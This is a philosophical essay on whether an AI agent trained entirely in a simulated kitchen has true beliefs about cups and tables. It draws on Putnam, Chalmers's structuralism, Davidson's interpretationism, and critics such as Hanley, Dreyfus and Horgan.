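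Many philosophers think the argument begs the question, because anyone who uses it against a skeptic must already know what their own words mean, which is hard to claim if that depends on whether they are in a vat. Thorpe (2018), in *Semantic self-knowledge and the vat argument*, argues that this charge is mistaken. A related complaint is that the causal theory makes the meanings of our own words unknowable to us. Ludwig (1992), in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*, denies this. Both disputes are about what an envatted thinker can know, and Agent A's belief about the cup could be true even if A had no idea what made it true.

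Agent A's case depends more on the third step, particularly the words "if they refer to anything". In *Skepticism revisited*, Hanley (2016) points out that if an envatted being's thoughts are about nothing, they aren't really beliefs about the world and are "not even false", so they can't be true either. Putnam suggests that the being's words may refer to processes inside the computer, in which case many of its beliefs may be true.

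### Why a cause is not enough

Chalmers agrees that an envatted being's words refer to things made of computation, but he doesn't think the causal theory can establish this. His counterexample is "phlogiston", chemists' former word for a substance they believed burning things gave off. Their use of the word had causes, including the fires they watched, but the word referred to nothing. A theory on which reference requires a causal connection doesn't specify which connections are sufficient. Perhaps A's word "cup" also refers to nothing, even though the simulator causes A to use it.

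Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance that they thought leaves a thing as it burns. Fires caused them to use the word, but it didn't refer to anything, because nothing involved in a fire was close enough to what they had in mind. So for Agent A, we should ask what something must be like for "cup" to refer to it, and whether anything in the simulator is like that.

The requirements for something to be what A's "cup" refers to are probably modest. A has no theory of what cups consist of. It has learned that a thing with a certain look stays where it is until something moves it, that the gripper can close around it, and that it falls when the gripper opens. Something in the simulation behaves like this, so A's "cup" seems much less likely than "phlogiston" to refer to nothing. A skeptic could insist that only a physical object can really fall or be gripped. Chalmers argues separately,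 without assuming a theory of reference, that a simulated world can meet the requirements of ordinary beliefs.

### Terms that shift and terms that don't

Chalmers thinks that some words change their reference inside a simulation, including names such as "Tucson" and many words for kinds of things, such as "hair" and "water". He considers others, such as "friend", "action", "philosopher" and "and", semantically neutral. A semantically neutral word means the same thing for inner duplicates in different environments, provided that the speakers don't rely on other people to settle what it means.

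Chalmers uses this distinction against Putnam. An envatted being may be unable to think truly that it is a brain in a vat, because what "brain" refers to depends on the thinker's environment. But Chalmers defines "envatted" as having a cognitive system that exchanges inputs and outputs with a computer simulation of a world, and he counts that word as neutral, so the being can correctly think "I am envatted." In his comparison, people who have seen the film *The Matrix* can rule out being in the Matrix, because the name refers to a particular system in a film within their own world, but they can't rule out being in a matrix, meaning any simulation of the relevant kind.

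Neutral terms also make some of an envatted being's beliefs harder to defend. Chalmers can defend its belief "I have hair" by saying that the belief is about virtual hair, which the being has. He can't defend "I have friends" in the same way, because "friend" means the same thing when the being uses it as when we do, so the belief is true only if the being literally has friends. Chalmers thinks that it does, in its own environment, provided that its companions have minds. They might be other envatted beings, or they might be simulated people, if computation is enough to give them minds.

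This matters for Agent A if someone adds a simulated person to the kitchen. A may believe that a person is sitting at the table and wants coffee. A's word "table" can refer to a simulated table, but Chalmers counts many mental concepts as neutral, and "wants" is plausibly one of them. If a ten-line script controls the figure, nobody wants coffee, and A is wrong. So an agent that has always been in a simulation could be wrong about the people in it even if it is right about the furniture and the simulator renders both equally well.

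### "Cup" from inside and from outside

Someone in the outer world may be right that there is no real cup in the simulator, and A's belief that the cup is on the table may also be true. Chalmers explains how both can be true by distinguishing two ways of thinking about a simulated world.

A woman drinking coffee at home might wonder whether she has always lived in a simulation. She can consider that world as actual, which means supposing that this is how things really are. On that supposition, the thing in her hand is still a cup, and cups are made of bits. She can also consider it as counterfactual, which means assuming that her own world is not a simulation and asking what would have been the case if she had grown up in one. She would then never have held a cup, only a virtual one, because her word "cup" refers to the kind of thing in her actual kitchen.

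English grammar distinguishes between supposing that a scenario is actual and treating it as counterfactual. "If I am in a simulation, cups are made of bits" is true, and so is "If I had been in a simulation, I would not have had a cup". "Water" works the same way. If the oceans turn out to contain XYZ instead of H2O, then water is XYZ. But if water is in fact H2O, oceans full of XYZ would not have been full of water.

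Chalmers associates a kind of content with each way of considering a world. A sentence's secondary intension is the set of worlds that make it true when considered as counterfactual. For "the cup is on the table", these are the worlds where the sort of thing that the speaker's "cup" actually refers to is in the right place. The sentence's primary intension is the set of worlds that make it true when considered as actual, roughly those where the cup-like thing in front of the speaker is on the table-like thing. The coffee drinker and her inner duplicate in a lifelong simulation share the primary intension but differ in the secondary one, and both can be right.

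Saying that A is wrong because the server room contains no cup mixes the two perspectives. It describes A's belief with an outsider's word, then checks the belief as if A had used that word in the outsider's sense. This mistake is hard to avoid in English. "A believes that the cup is on the table" makes it easy to commit, and "A believes that the simulated cup is on the simulated table" implies that A has an idea of simulation, which it may not have.

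### Hanley's objection

All this treats "cup" as if it worked like "water". Hanley doubts that enough words do. He observes that the terms whose reference shifts on Chalmers's account seem to classify things by structure, while the neutral terms seem to classify them by function. H2O and XYZ differ in structure, but someone can be a philosopher whatever they are made of. Hanley wonders whether "river" requires H2O, and he thinks "desert" and "city" are arguably as neutral as "friend". Chalmers himself lists "computer" as neutral, and "cup" seems more like "computer" than "water", since what a cup does matters more than what it is made of.

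The difficulty arises because a name refers only to the individual at the other end of the causal chain, while a kind term also covers things the speaker has never had contact with. If an envatted being's word "city" is neutral, it applies to cities in the outer world too. Suppose a brain in a vat is in a laboratory in Tucson, a desert city, while its simulated body is at sea. Its thought "I am not in a desert city" seems true of its simulated surroundings and false of the laboratory, and Hanley sees no good way to decide between them. He calls this predicament semantic strangeness. Since people can't be certain which of their words are neutral, he argues, they can't rule out being in it, and the skeptic's doubts return.

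Semantic strangeness is only a minor problem for Agent A's belief about the cup. If "cup" is neutral, it also covers the technician's mug, but A's belief is about the particular cup in front of its camera. The mug is no more of a problem for that belief than the cups in a neighbor's kitchen are for our beliefs about our own cups.

However, if "cup" is neutral, it is no longer enough to say that A's word refers to whatever regularly causes A to use it. As with friends, the thing in the simulator would literally have to be a cup, so it would have to do what cups do. It can hold simulated coffee, and A's word "coffee" plausibly does shift to refer to that. If being a cup also requires that someone could drink from it, A's beliefs about cups may be false, because nobody in the kitchen can drink. But it is hard to see how A, which has only filled and carried cups, would have acquired a concept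 with that requirement.

Hanley's example about the desert city is harder because A also has beliefs about where it is. If A's hardware is in a desert, A might be wrong to think that it is indoors, in a kitchen, and nowhere near a desert. One reply is that this depends on what "in" and "near" pick out, as well as "desert". A uses its idea of location to track the simulated robot, which moves when A sends commands to the wheels, and has never used it to track a server. If A's words for location pick out relations within the simulation, then A is in the kitchen and not near a desert, even if "desert" is neutral. This reply works only if spatial terms can shift, which some philosophers deny.

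Hanley also gives an example that doesn't depend on location. An envatted being could think "There is no world in which I am envatted", which would be false. But that is a status belief, and a false status belief doesn't make the being wrong about its cups.

Hanley considers removing the strangeness entirely through a view he calls global structuralism, on which every kind term contains a hidden requirement about what things are made of at the most basic level. Whatever plays the part of a city in a simulation would then strictly be a city*, a different kind of thing from a city, and an envatted being's "city" would never apply to physical cities. But the outer world might itself be a simulation, in which case its cities would also consist of bits, the being's word would apply to them, and the strangeness would return. Hanley says he cannot tell from his experience whether he is in such a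 nested simulation.

This last worry is about knowledge more than truth. If our own world turned out to be a simulation, Agent A's "cup" might apply to our cups as well as the one in its kitchen, but the cup in its kitchen would still be on the table.

### Interpreting Agent A with charity

Davidson's argument starts with a radical interpreter, someone trying to understand a stranger without knowing what the stranger believes or what the stranger's words mean. As Pritchard (2013) explains in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, it is hard to work out the meanings without knowing the beliefs, or the beliefs without knowing the meanings. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and fit together. If the stranger utters the same sentence whenever a rabbit runs past, the interpreter can guess that it means "there's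 a rabbit" and correct the guess later if necessary.

When two interpreters predict Agent A's movements equally well, the principle of charity favors the one who finds fewer mistakes in its beliefs. An interpreter who takes those beliefs to be about china cups and wooden tables has to say that A is wrong about almost everything, even though it finds the cup, fills it and carries it to the table without spilling. An interpreter who takes them to be about the simulated kitchen finds only occasional mistakes.

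The second interpreter still has to say which cause A's belief is about. The cup's entry in s_t affects the image, which affects A's network, so the belief might seem to be about the image instead of the cup. *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters* (Reynolds 1993) discusses the same question about a rabbit and the light that travels from it to the eye. Reynolds admits that he has no complete answer but suggests looking at behavior. A person who sees a rabbit acts toward the rabbit, not toward the light just in front of the eye. Agent A's actions likewise go into the function f, which changes the simulator's state. When A closes its gripper, the simulated cup moves, and the image changes only as a result. A may also reach for the same cup from the left or the right, guided by very different images.

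So far, charity is only a rule for interpreting a speaker so that most of their beliefs agree with the interpreter's. The interpreter's beliefs might be false, so two people could understand each other perfectly because they shared the same errors.

### The omniscient interpreter

Davidson tried to close this gap by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what would cause a speaker to assent to any sentence. He argued that this interpreter would use the same method as any other interpreter and would therefore find most of the speaker's beliefs true. Since the interpreter makes no mistakes, those beliefs would actually be true.

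Reynolds defends a more careful version. For any world that contains a believer, there could be a second world that is the same in every respect that doesn't concern what people believe or mean, except for whatever is needed to add an omniscient interpreter. That interpreter has to agree with most of the beliefs she attributes to the believer, and her own beliefs are all true, so most of the believer's beliefs are true in the second world. Because the two worlds hardly differ, most of them are true in the first world too. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton had objected that the nearest possible world with an omniscient interpreter might be very unlike ours. Reynolds's version answers this objection because it needs only a possible world that is otherwise the same as ours, whether or not it is the nearest one with an omniscient interpreter.

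Other objections are harder to answer. Pritchard asks why an omniscient being would need charity, since ordinary interpreters rely on it largely because they don't know what causes people to speak. He also describes Kirk Ludwig's parody, in which an "omnignorant" interpreter is mostly wrong about the world. If communication requires broad agreement, and we could communicate with this interpreter, then most of our beliefs are false. Rejecting the parody requires a prior reason to think that massive error is impossible, which would make the omniscient interpreter unnecessary. Goldberg (2003) discusses the charge that the argument shows only that most beliefs could be true, which a skeptic can accept.

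Davidson published the argument in 1977 and wrote in 1999 that he regretted it. *On the Conceivability of an Omniscient Interpreter* (2007) defends the argument but identifies its main weakness as the assumption that an omniscient interpreter would use the same methods as a fallible human.

Agent A could have something close to an omniscient interpreter. An experimenter can read the simulator's state at every step, inspect A's network, and rerun the same moment with the cup moved to see what A would have done. This largely removes the worry that A and its interpreter share the same errors about the kitchen. But it makes Pritchard's question more pressing, because an experimenter with all this information might still conclude that a simulated cup causes A's belief but that the belief is about china cups, and is false. If that conclusion is mistaken, there must be a reason why.

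### Humans in the void

Reynolds looks for such a reason in a story that resembles Agent A's. Aliens take cells from human embryos and raise exact replicas of people on Earth. Each replica floats in empty space, thousands of miles from any ordinary object, while alien machinery produces the right effects at the surface of the body. A woman in the void lifts a fork that isn't there, and food appears in her throat. She steps out of the way of a car that doesn't exist, or gets hurt if she doesn't. Anyone who saw her would think she was completely deluded.

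Reynolds denies that she is. She has spent years adjusting to the machinery, and her health depends on getting it right. A complete technical description of it would not help her get through the day. Agent A is in much the same position. Training corrected it when it reached for the wrong place, and a printout of s_t would not help it pick up a cup. But Reynolds acknowledges that a useful belief can be false.

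In his better argument, a visitor agrees to spend five minutes in the void, knowing when the artificial input will start, and then seems to be standing on a city street in the rain. The visitor has the same experiences as a permanent resident and may behave the same way, but doesn't believe that it is raining. Reynolds concludes that experience and bodily movement alone can't settle what someone believes, because the person's history can matter too. If he is right, the fact that the woman feels and moves like someone in the rain isn't enough to show that she is deluded.

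This persuasively undermines one reason for calling her deluded, but it doesn't show that her beliefs are about the alien machinery. They might still be about nothing. Reynolds addresses this problem with a comparison to George Berkeley, who thought that God caused people's sensations without any material objects. Berkeley thought that other philosophers were wrong about the nature of tables, but not about whether they were sitting at one. Reynolds argues that if the woman learned about the machinery, she should take the same attitude to her companions in the void, and so should we.

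Agent A is a better case for Reynolds than the woman. Reynolds has to answer Colin McGinn, who holds that the biological function of behavior is evidence of what beliefs are about. Human behavior evolved among solid objects, so this evidence suggests that the woman has false beliefs about solid objects. Agent A's behavior developed in the simulator, so McGinn's evidence supports the same interpretation as the causes do.

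### Causes without the interpreter

Davidson eventually thought he could make his case without an omniscient being. According to Pritchard, Davidson's argument depends on a form of externalism. Davidson holds that, in the simplest cases, what people apply a concept to determines which concept it is. A person's basic beliefs therefore can't be systematically wrong about their own causes. "Phlogiston" doesn't refute this, because chemists arrived at phlogiston by theorizing, whereas Agent A applies "cup" to something it sees and picks up.

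Michael Williams objected that this sort of truth might not be worth much. If people were brains in vats connected to loudspeakers, an omniscient interpreter would take their utterances to be about events in the computer, but the people would not understand their own words that way. Their beliefs would be mostly true, but they would still be badly wrong about their situation. This is a serious objection in the case of people, but it may not apply to Agent A, because an agent with no view about what cups are ultimately made of cannot be wrong about that.

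Others, following Barry Stroud, reply that Davidson shows at most that we must regard beliefs as mostly true, not that they are. How much this matters depends on what a belief is. For an interpretationist, the two claims barely differ. But someone who thinks that Agent A's beliefs are representations in its network can accept that an interpreter needs charity and still ask what those representations are about.

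Agent A is a more awkward problem for Davidson's own version, because A has always been alone. Davidson argues that a thought has a definite object only if two creatures react to the same thing and to each other's reactions. He calls this triangulation, because the cause of the thought lies where the lines from the two creatures cross. The experimenter can't be the second creature, because A never perceives the experimenter. If Davidson is right, A has no thoughts, and so no true or false ones. That might change if a second robot joined A in the kitchen and the two passed the cup back and forth. But a second robot seems a lot to require, since Reynolds's appeal to behavior already gives a reason to pick the cup over the image when there is only one.

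### When appearances mislead

Davidson also started from the sentences that a speaker accepts, which would rule out Agent A because it has no language. Pautz (2021) describes a newer form of interpretationism, due to the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams, that does not start from sentences. The example is Sally, an early human who has no language. When Sally sees a tomato, her perception represents something red and round because it has the biological function of being caused by such things. The correct interpretation of her beliefs and desires is then the one that makes her most reasonable overall. Suppose that she picks the tomato. It would be wrong to interpret her as taking it for a lump of mud and wanting to eat mud, even though this would explain her action, because what she sees gives her no reason to believe in mud and the interpretation therefore makes her less reasonable.

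We can extend this theory to Agent A if training can give A's perceptual states functions, as evolution did for Sally's. When A sees the simulated cup, it has a reason to believe that the cup is there, and A is most reasonable if it believes this. But someone with misleading evidence can reason well and still end up with false beliefs, so this form of interpretationism doesn't guarantee truth as directly as Davidson's charity does.

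An old puzzle concerns twisted interpretations, which assign bizarre referents to all of a thinker's concepts in such a way that every complete thought is still true in exactly the same circumstances. Williams had argued that such interpretations are wrong because bizarre properties can't explain anything, so a thinker who used them to make sense of what she saw would be less reasonable. Imogen Dickie argues that in a misleading world this appeal to reasonableness may not secure reference. *Reply to Critics* (Williams 2021) describes her example and responds to it.

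In Dickie's example, Sally watches red balls turn upward and concludes that all red balls do. In fact, a demon is hitting them with a tennis racquet on a whim, regardless of color. Redness then explains the balls' motion no better than a bizarre property would, so it is no longer clear why the correct interpretation should take Sally's concept to be about redness. Yet Dickie thinks Sally is clearly thinking about the particular ball she is watching.

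A simulator could easily produce the same situation. The function g uses a cup's color to draw the image, but f may ignore color when it computes how the cup moves. Suppose a hidden routine nudges some cups toward the edge of the table, and all the cups it has nudged so far happened to be red. Agent A concludes that red cups slide. This conclusion is false, because color in this kitchen affects only how things look.

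Williams replies that Sally's explanation is good even though it is false, because it is simple, fits what she has seen, and uses the kind of property that good explanations use. Her error comes from biased data, not bad reasoning, so interpreting her as thinking about redness still makes her more reasonable than a twisted interpretation does. He recognizes that this depends on what makes a way of forming beliefs good. If the test were how well it works in the demon's world, Dickie would be right. Williams says the test is how well it works in normal worlds, and he counts the demon's world as abnormal even for those who live there.

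That is harder to accept for Agent A. The kitchen with the hidden routine is the only world in which A has learned anything, and calling it abnormal for A seems to judge A by an outside standard. But even if Dickie's objection succeeds, it makes few of A's beliefs false. Twisted interpretations leave the truth of every complete thought unchanged, so doubt about whether A's concept refers to redness adds no errors. The misleading pattern adds only limited errors. A can be wrong that the cup in front of it will slide because it is red, and still be right that the cup is red and close to the edge of the table.

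## Structure: whether a simulated world satisfies ordinary beliefs

Theories of reference leave open whether Agent A's "cup" refers to something in the simulator or to nothing. Chalmers instead starts by asking what a world must be like for ordinary beliefs about it to be true, and argues that a simulated world can be like that. If he is right, claims about reference follow from his argument, so he doesn't have to assume them.

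Other philosophers had already denied that a lifelong victim of deception is mostly wrong. In 1949, O. K. Bouwsma imagined an evil demon who makes flowers out of paper. Bouwsma argued that these flowers are an illusion because people can discover the trick, but that there would be no illusion if the flowers passed every test that anyone could ever perform. Chalmers rejects this reasoning in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, because we can easily understand the idea of an illusion that nobody can discover. His own argument doesn't depend on whether the person in the simulation could find out, so it would still apply to Agent A if an experimenter told A about the simulator.

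### Three hypotheses about the world

Chalmers starts with three hypotheses about the ordinary world. He thinks that each is coherent and that nobody can rule any of them out with certainty. His argument has six steps:

1. Creation hypothesis: beings outside physical space and time created physical space and time and everything in them.
2. Computational hypothesis: computational processes underlie the smallest physical processes, much as chemical processes underlie biological ones.
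3. Mind-body hypothesis: a person's mind is and always has been outside physical space and time, but it receives its perceptual input from physical processes and sends its output to them.
4. None of these hypotheses would make most of the person's ordinary beliefs false, and neither would all of them together.
5. Someone who accepts that they have always been in a matrix should accept the combination, and also that the creators designed the computation as a simulation of a world. Someone who accepts all of this should accept that they have always been in a matrix.
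6. So someone who accepts that they have always been in a matrix can keep most of their ordinary beliefs.

Many religious people already accept the creation hypothesis, and they don't doubt that they have hands. The creator could be a fairly ordinary being with advanced technology. Accepting the hypothesis might mean giving up atheism, but it wouldn't change anyone's beliefs about everyday objects.

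The computational hypothesis is more speculative, although Edward Fredkin and Stephen Wolfram have taken it seriously. If it is true, electrons, like molecules, consist of something more basic. We would have to stop thinking of electrons as fundamental, but electrons and tables would still exist. Some people object that a world can't consist of bare zeros and ones. Chalmers doesn't need to settle this, because the bits in a matrix consist of something too, such as voltages in the creators' computer.

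Descartes believed something like the mind-body hypothesis. If he was right about his mind, it would be strange to conclude from this that he had never sat in a chair.

The combination could be worse than its parts only if the parts interfered with each other. They don't seem to, since they concern separate matters: where the world came from, what underlies its physics, and where the thinker's mind is.

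It is less obvious that being in a matrix amounts to this combination. In a matrix, a cognitive system outside the simulation receives inputs from it and sends outputs to it, as the mind-body hypothesis requires. Computation underlies everything the person perceives, and somebody outside created it. Chalmers's claim is about what people should accept about their own situation. He doesn't think our physics would be computational just because somebody here built a matrix for somebody else.

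All of this is speculation for people, but an engineer could confirm each part for Agent A. Programmers created A's kitchen, the simulator computes everything in it, and A's network runs as a separate program. A pure sim version of A would be part of the simulation, so the mind-body hypothesis would not apply. Chalmers thinks most beliefs about the external world would still be true in that case, if computation is enough for a mind. A critic can still dispute whether a computed cup is enough to make A's belief about a cup true.

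### When a simulation is enough

Critics of Chalmers argue that a matrix contains a simulation of physical processes but no physical processes, just as a simulated bridge carries no traffic. If they are right, someone in a matrix should not accept the computational hypothesis, because it is a claim about what physical processes consist of and is true only if they exist.

Chalmers agrees that simulating something is not, in general, the same as making it real. His reply relies on two principles:

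- Any abstract computation that could simulate physical space and time could also turn out to underlie real physical processes.
- If a computation could underlie physical processes, it doesn't matter what carries it out, or whether somebody built that thing as a simulation.

To simulate a universe completely, a computation needs an element for every particle, and changes in the elements have to match changes in the particles. Chalmers concludes that any such computation has enough causal detail to underlie physics, if any computation does.

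To support the principle about what carries out the computation, he asks us to imagine that scientists discover a computational level beneath atoms. They would wonder what lies beneath that level, but none of the many possible answers would lead them to conclude that there are no atoms. This argument is persuasive because it relies only on how we would react to a discovery about our own world. Still, an opponent could insist that whatever carries out the computation has to be arranged in space in the right way, and most of the later dispute is about this objection.

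Chalmers also requires that the processes simulating an object cause people's experiences of it in the right way. If a simulation runs on a computer and nobody is connected to it, he says, it is simply a simulation. This explains why the simulated bridge seemed such a good counterexample, since the engineer looks at it from outside and has never crossed a bridge of that kind.

Agent A's kitchen is much less detailed than the universe in Chalmers's argument. The simulator records a cup's position and orientation, but not the state of its atoms. Chalmers extends his argument to simulations without microscopic detail. He thinks beliefs about everyday objects would still be true in them, while beliefs about atoms, which Agent A doesn't have, might not be.

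### Structure and the word "mass"

In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, Chalmers gives a second argument, meant to explain why the first one works. Structuralism about the physical world is the view that every claim about physical things is equivalent to a claim about structure, which is roughly how things relate to one another, what causes what, and how all this affects experience.

Philosophers usually spell this out with a method from Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. Suppose that a theory T describes what charge does. It describes how charge is related to other properties and to what we observe. Now replace the word "charge" with a variable φ and claim only that something fits the description:

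∃φ T(φ)

In words, there is a property φ that does everything T says charge does. On this view the new sentence captures everything the original theory meant, because "charge" only ever meant "the property that plays the charge role." We can treat ordinary claims the same way. Chalmers's example is "There is an object with mass two kilograms three meters from me," which becomes

∃x ∃φ ∃ψ (R₁(φ) & R₂(ψ) & φ(x) = 2 & ψ(x, me) = 3).

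Here φ and ψ replace the words "mass" and "distance", R₁ is the mass role, and R₂ is the distance role. There is an object x, a function φ that plays the mass role and assigns 2 to x, and a function ψ that plays the distance role and assigns 3 to the pair of x and me.

The argument starts from the premise that every physical claim is equivalent to a structural claim. If a positive structural claim is true in an ordinary world, it is also true in a complete simulation of that world, because the simulation reproduces the world's causal structure. So the positive physical claims that are true in the ordinary world are also true for someone who has always lived in the simulation.

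Suppose that the kitchen simulator stores a number for each object, and that f uses this number to compute how hard the gripper has to pull to get the object moving. That number plays the role of mass. If A believes that the full cup is heavier than the empty one, its belief is true as long as the simulator gives the full cup the higher number and computes its motion accordingly.

Jonathan Vogel criticizes structuralism of this kind in *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism*. According to Chalmers, Vogel argues that a simulation differs in structure from the world it simulates, because the properties in a simulation are less fundamental, no strict law of nature connects them, and a processor mediates every interaction between them. The simulation also belongs to a larger world, and somebody might switch it off.

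Chalmers accepts these differences but denies that they matter to ordinary claims. We could discover any of them about our own universe. If it turned out that mass was not fundamental, or that a god sustained the law of gravity, we would not conclude that nothing had mass. So the ordinary concept of mass doesn't require the features that a simulation lacks. This answers Vogel fairly well for ordinary claims about mass, but the claim that mass is fundamental would be false in a simulation. An AI system that did theoretical physics in its simulated world could be wrong about claims of this kind.

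Structuralism might also seem to imply that a few grams of circuitry could contain something with a mass of 331 million kilograms. That is the mass of the Empire State Building, and a perfect simulation of the building could run on circuitry that light. If mass is a matter of structure, and the simulation has the building's structure, then something in it would seem to have the building's mass. Chalmers avoids this conclusion by distinguishing the mass role from the property that plays it. Our word "mass" refers to the property that plays that role for us. The circuitry has a few grams of it, and nothing in the simulation has 331 million kilograms of it. For someone who has always lived in the simulation, a computational property plays the role, so their word "mass" refers to that property instead.

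The words "for us" are needed because more than one property can play the role of location. Suppose the server runs a hundred copies of Agent A's kitchen, each with a cup in a different place. Each copy has its own property that plays the role. A's beliefs are about the copy that sends A its images and responds to its commands, so a cup on the floor in copy 57 doesn't make A wrong.

Agent A's beliefs can be true without it knowing any of this, just as people had true beliefs about heavy objects long before anyone thought of structuralism. Chalmers makes a similar point when he considers the complaint that his reply to the skeptic is too intellectual.

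### Newman's problem

Chalmers's structural claims refer to causes and experiences as well as logic and mathematics. Carnap and Bertrand Russell had hoped to describe structure using only logic and mathematics, but around 1927 Carnap and the mathematician Max Newman independently noticed that such descriptions are far too easy to satisfy.

Suppose a description of a kitchen specifies only that there are 1,000 objects and that a certain relation holds between some pairs of them. We can match these objects one to one with any 1,000 pebbles on a beach, and define a relation that holds between two pebbles whenever the original relation holds between the matching objects. The pebbles now satisfy the description. Almost any world with enough things in it would also satisfy it, so if beliefs about kitchens had only this much content, it would be nearly impossible for them to be false.

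The usual solution to Newman's objection is to require more of the relations. The relation between the pebbles is an arbitrary list of pairs, and no pebble ever moves because of it. Chalmers therefore requires reasonably natural properties connected by causes and laws, so his structuralism isn't pure. Bueno and Meier, in *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, solve the problem with Carnap's idea of relations that are real, physical and open to experience, and conclude that pure structuralism must be abandoned.

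Naturalness also allows for illusions. If "red" meant whatever causes reddish experiences, a white cup under a red lamp would be red. Chalmers argues that redness is not a list of everything that ever causes such experiences, because such a list is not a natural property, although he admits that he has no precise account of how to weigh naturalness against what is normal. The same argument has to apply to Agent A, because otherwise a bowl that it mistakes for a cup in bad light would count as a cup.

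Philosophers have raised a similar worry about computers. With a clever enough mapping between a program's states and the states of a wall, any wall might seem to be running any program. Saying that a server computes a kitchen would then mean very little. Chalmers also requires that the machine's states cause one another in the pattern the program specifies, and that a different state would have led to a different result. The server meets this requirement. If the gripper's recorded position had been a few centimeters to the left, the cup would have stayed on the table.

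### Dreyfus on causes

The reply to Newman works only if a simulation contains real causation, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted. Chalmers reports that Dreyfus agreed with him that people in a matrix would have mostly true beliefs, but thought many of their beliefs about causes would be false, such as the belief that germs cause disease or that the sun warms things.

Chalmers answers that virtual germs really cause virtual disease, because one process in the computer causes another. He gives a similar reply to Peter Godfrey-Smith, who suggests that a simulated brain might represent the electrical oscillations in neurons without having them. Chalmers points out that parts of the computer affect other parts in real patterns of oscillation, even if no ions cross a cell membrane.

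Dreyfus would be right about a film. A picture of a hand pushing a cup doesn't cause the next picture, of the cup falling, because both come from the same recording. In Agent A's kitchen, f computes where the cup goes next partly from the gripper's position, so A is right that its push made the cup fall.

However, a simulator can produce the right movements through different causes. Suppose the programmers found friction too difficult to compute, so they made the simulator attach the cup to the gripper whenever the fingers close around it. A would still be right that closing the gripper allowed it to lift the cup, but wrong if it believed that the cup stayed in the gripper because the fingers were squeezing it. Beliefs about causes are therefore at greater risk of being false than beliefs about where things are, and Dreyfus's objection is a useful warning about simplified simulators even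 if it fails as a general claim.

### Space is whatever plays the space role

Agent A believes that the cup is near the sink. In the server, the numbers for the cup and the sink may be on different chips, and they don't get closer together when A moves the cup toward the sink. A critic could accept everything Chalmers says about mass and still object that nothing in the computer is near anything else in the way A thinks. Hanley's example of the desert city raised the same problem, because A can be right that it is indoors only if its spatial concepts are about relations within the simulation.

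In *Finding Space in a Nonspatial World*, Chalmers defends spatial functionalism, the view that space is whatever plays the space role. This role has three main parts: things move continuously, they interact more when they are close together, and distances and shapes normally cause the corresponding experiences, so that distant things tend to look distant. Chalmers traces a slogan for the second part, "Distance is what there's no action at," to the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith.

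The coordinates in the kitchen's state s_t play this role quite well. When the arm carries the cup, the cup's coordinates change in small steps. The simulator lets two objects collide only if their coordinates nearly match, and g uses the coordinates to draw the image. The physical location of the numbers on the chips doesn't affect any of this. There may be exceptions, such as when a trial ends and the simulator instantly returns the cup to its starting position. Chalmers can allow them because he requires only that action and motion across a distance be less common, not that they never happen.

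Chalmers has two main reasons for thinking that ordinary spatial beliefs require no more than this. The first comes from variations on Twin Earth by his student Brad Thompson, who imagined a Doubled Earth, where "one meter" refers to what we call two meters, and an El Greco World, where "square" refers to what we call rectangles. Chalmers takes these cases to show that our words for sizes and shapes refer to whatever causes our spatial experiences, so people in those worlds would not be wrong about the size and shape of their furniture.

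The other reason comes from physics. According to relativity, an object's shape depends on the reference frame, and many physicists who work on quantum gravity think that space is not fundamental. Few people conclude from this that ordinary beliefs about size, such as the belief that someone is six feet tall, are false. If space can consist of something nonspatial, there is no obvious reason why it couldn't consist of computation.

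Beliefs about time are easier to satisfy. The simulator computes the moment when the cup tips before the moment when it lands, so events in the kitchen happen in the same order as the corresponding events in the computer, even if the simulation runs much faster or slower than the kitchen's own clock.

### Horgan and the fall from Eden

The philosopher Terry Horgan thinks all this leaves out what we learn about space from experience. As Chalmers presents Horgan's view in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, experience directly acquaints us with spatial properties and relations. Someone who sees a cup to the left of a sink knows what it is for one thing to be to the left of another, and takes the cup and the sink to be related in that way. An envatted brain has the same experience and attributes the same relation, but nothing around it stands in that relation, so on this view most of its beliefs are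 false. Horgan calls the feeling that this is obvious a Cartesian intuition.

Chalmers accepts part of this. He imagines a Garden of Eden where everything is exactly as it appears. Apples there have a simple quality of redness spread over their surfaces, and space is a single, absolute container for everything. Our experience presents the world as if it were Eden. He calls this the Edenic content of experience and agrees that it would be false in a simulation.

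The Edenic content of ordinary beliefs is also false outside a simulation. Science has found that apples have complicated surfaces that reflect some kinds of light more than others, and has found no sign of a simple quality of redness, but apples are still red in the ordinary sense. Relativity similarly casts doubt on Edenic space, yet Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If the truth of ordinary beliefs doesn't depend on their Edenic content, then a simulated world is no worse than ours in this respect.

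Horgan already accepts much the same view of color. He thinks color experiences are always misleading, while the judgment that an apple is red is often true. He refuses to extend this view to space because he thinks the space we live in is as experience presents it. Chalmers replies that experience presents space as absolute, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

Horgan also argues that a simulation's digital properties aren't eligible to count as space, even in the less demanding sense, partly because people in a simulation don't perceive any genuine objects that could have such properties. This position is weaker than the one he started with, because the Cartesian intuition was about Edenic space and doesn't obviously support a restriction on what else our spatial words could refer to. However, Chalmers's reply that people in a simulation perceive real digital objects is also controversial.

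### Qualities that a simulation might lack

Chalmers's reply to Horgan depends on the real world not being much like Eden. Some theories of consciousness imply that the real world is more like Eden than physics suggests. According to panpsychism, properties of consciousness, or their ingredients, are as basic to the physical world as mass and charge. According to panqualityism, qualities such as greenness exist throughout the physical world, including in grass, whether or not anyone experiences them.

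Summers and Arvan (2021), in *Two New Doubts About Simulation Arguments*, argue that a digital simulation would lack these qualities. They compare a mercury thermometer, in which mercury expands, with a digital simulation of one, which only assigns numbers to degrees of expansion. A simulated lawn would likewise have a code for green without any greenness. They conclude that if panpsychism or panqualityism is true, being in a simulation would be a substantially skeptical scenario. They don't commit to either theory, but they point out that Chalmers has worked on both.

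This objection is better than Horgan's in one respect, because it explains how the real world could have something that a simulation would lack. Chalmers could no longer reply that the simulation is no worse off than the real world. But he also argues that perception and science tell us how things affect us and each other, and that our ordinary conception of the world leaves open what things are like in themselves. We call grass green without knowing whether panqualityism is true, and we would still do so if it turned out to be false, which suggests that the ordinary belief doesn't depend on it.

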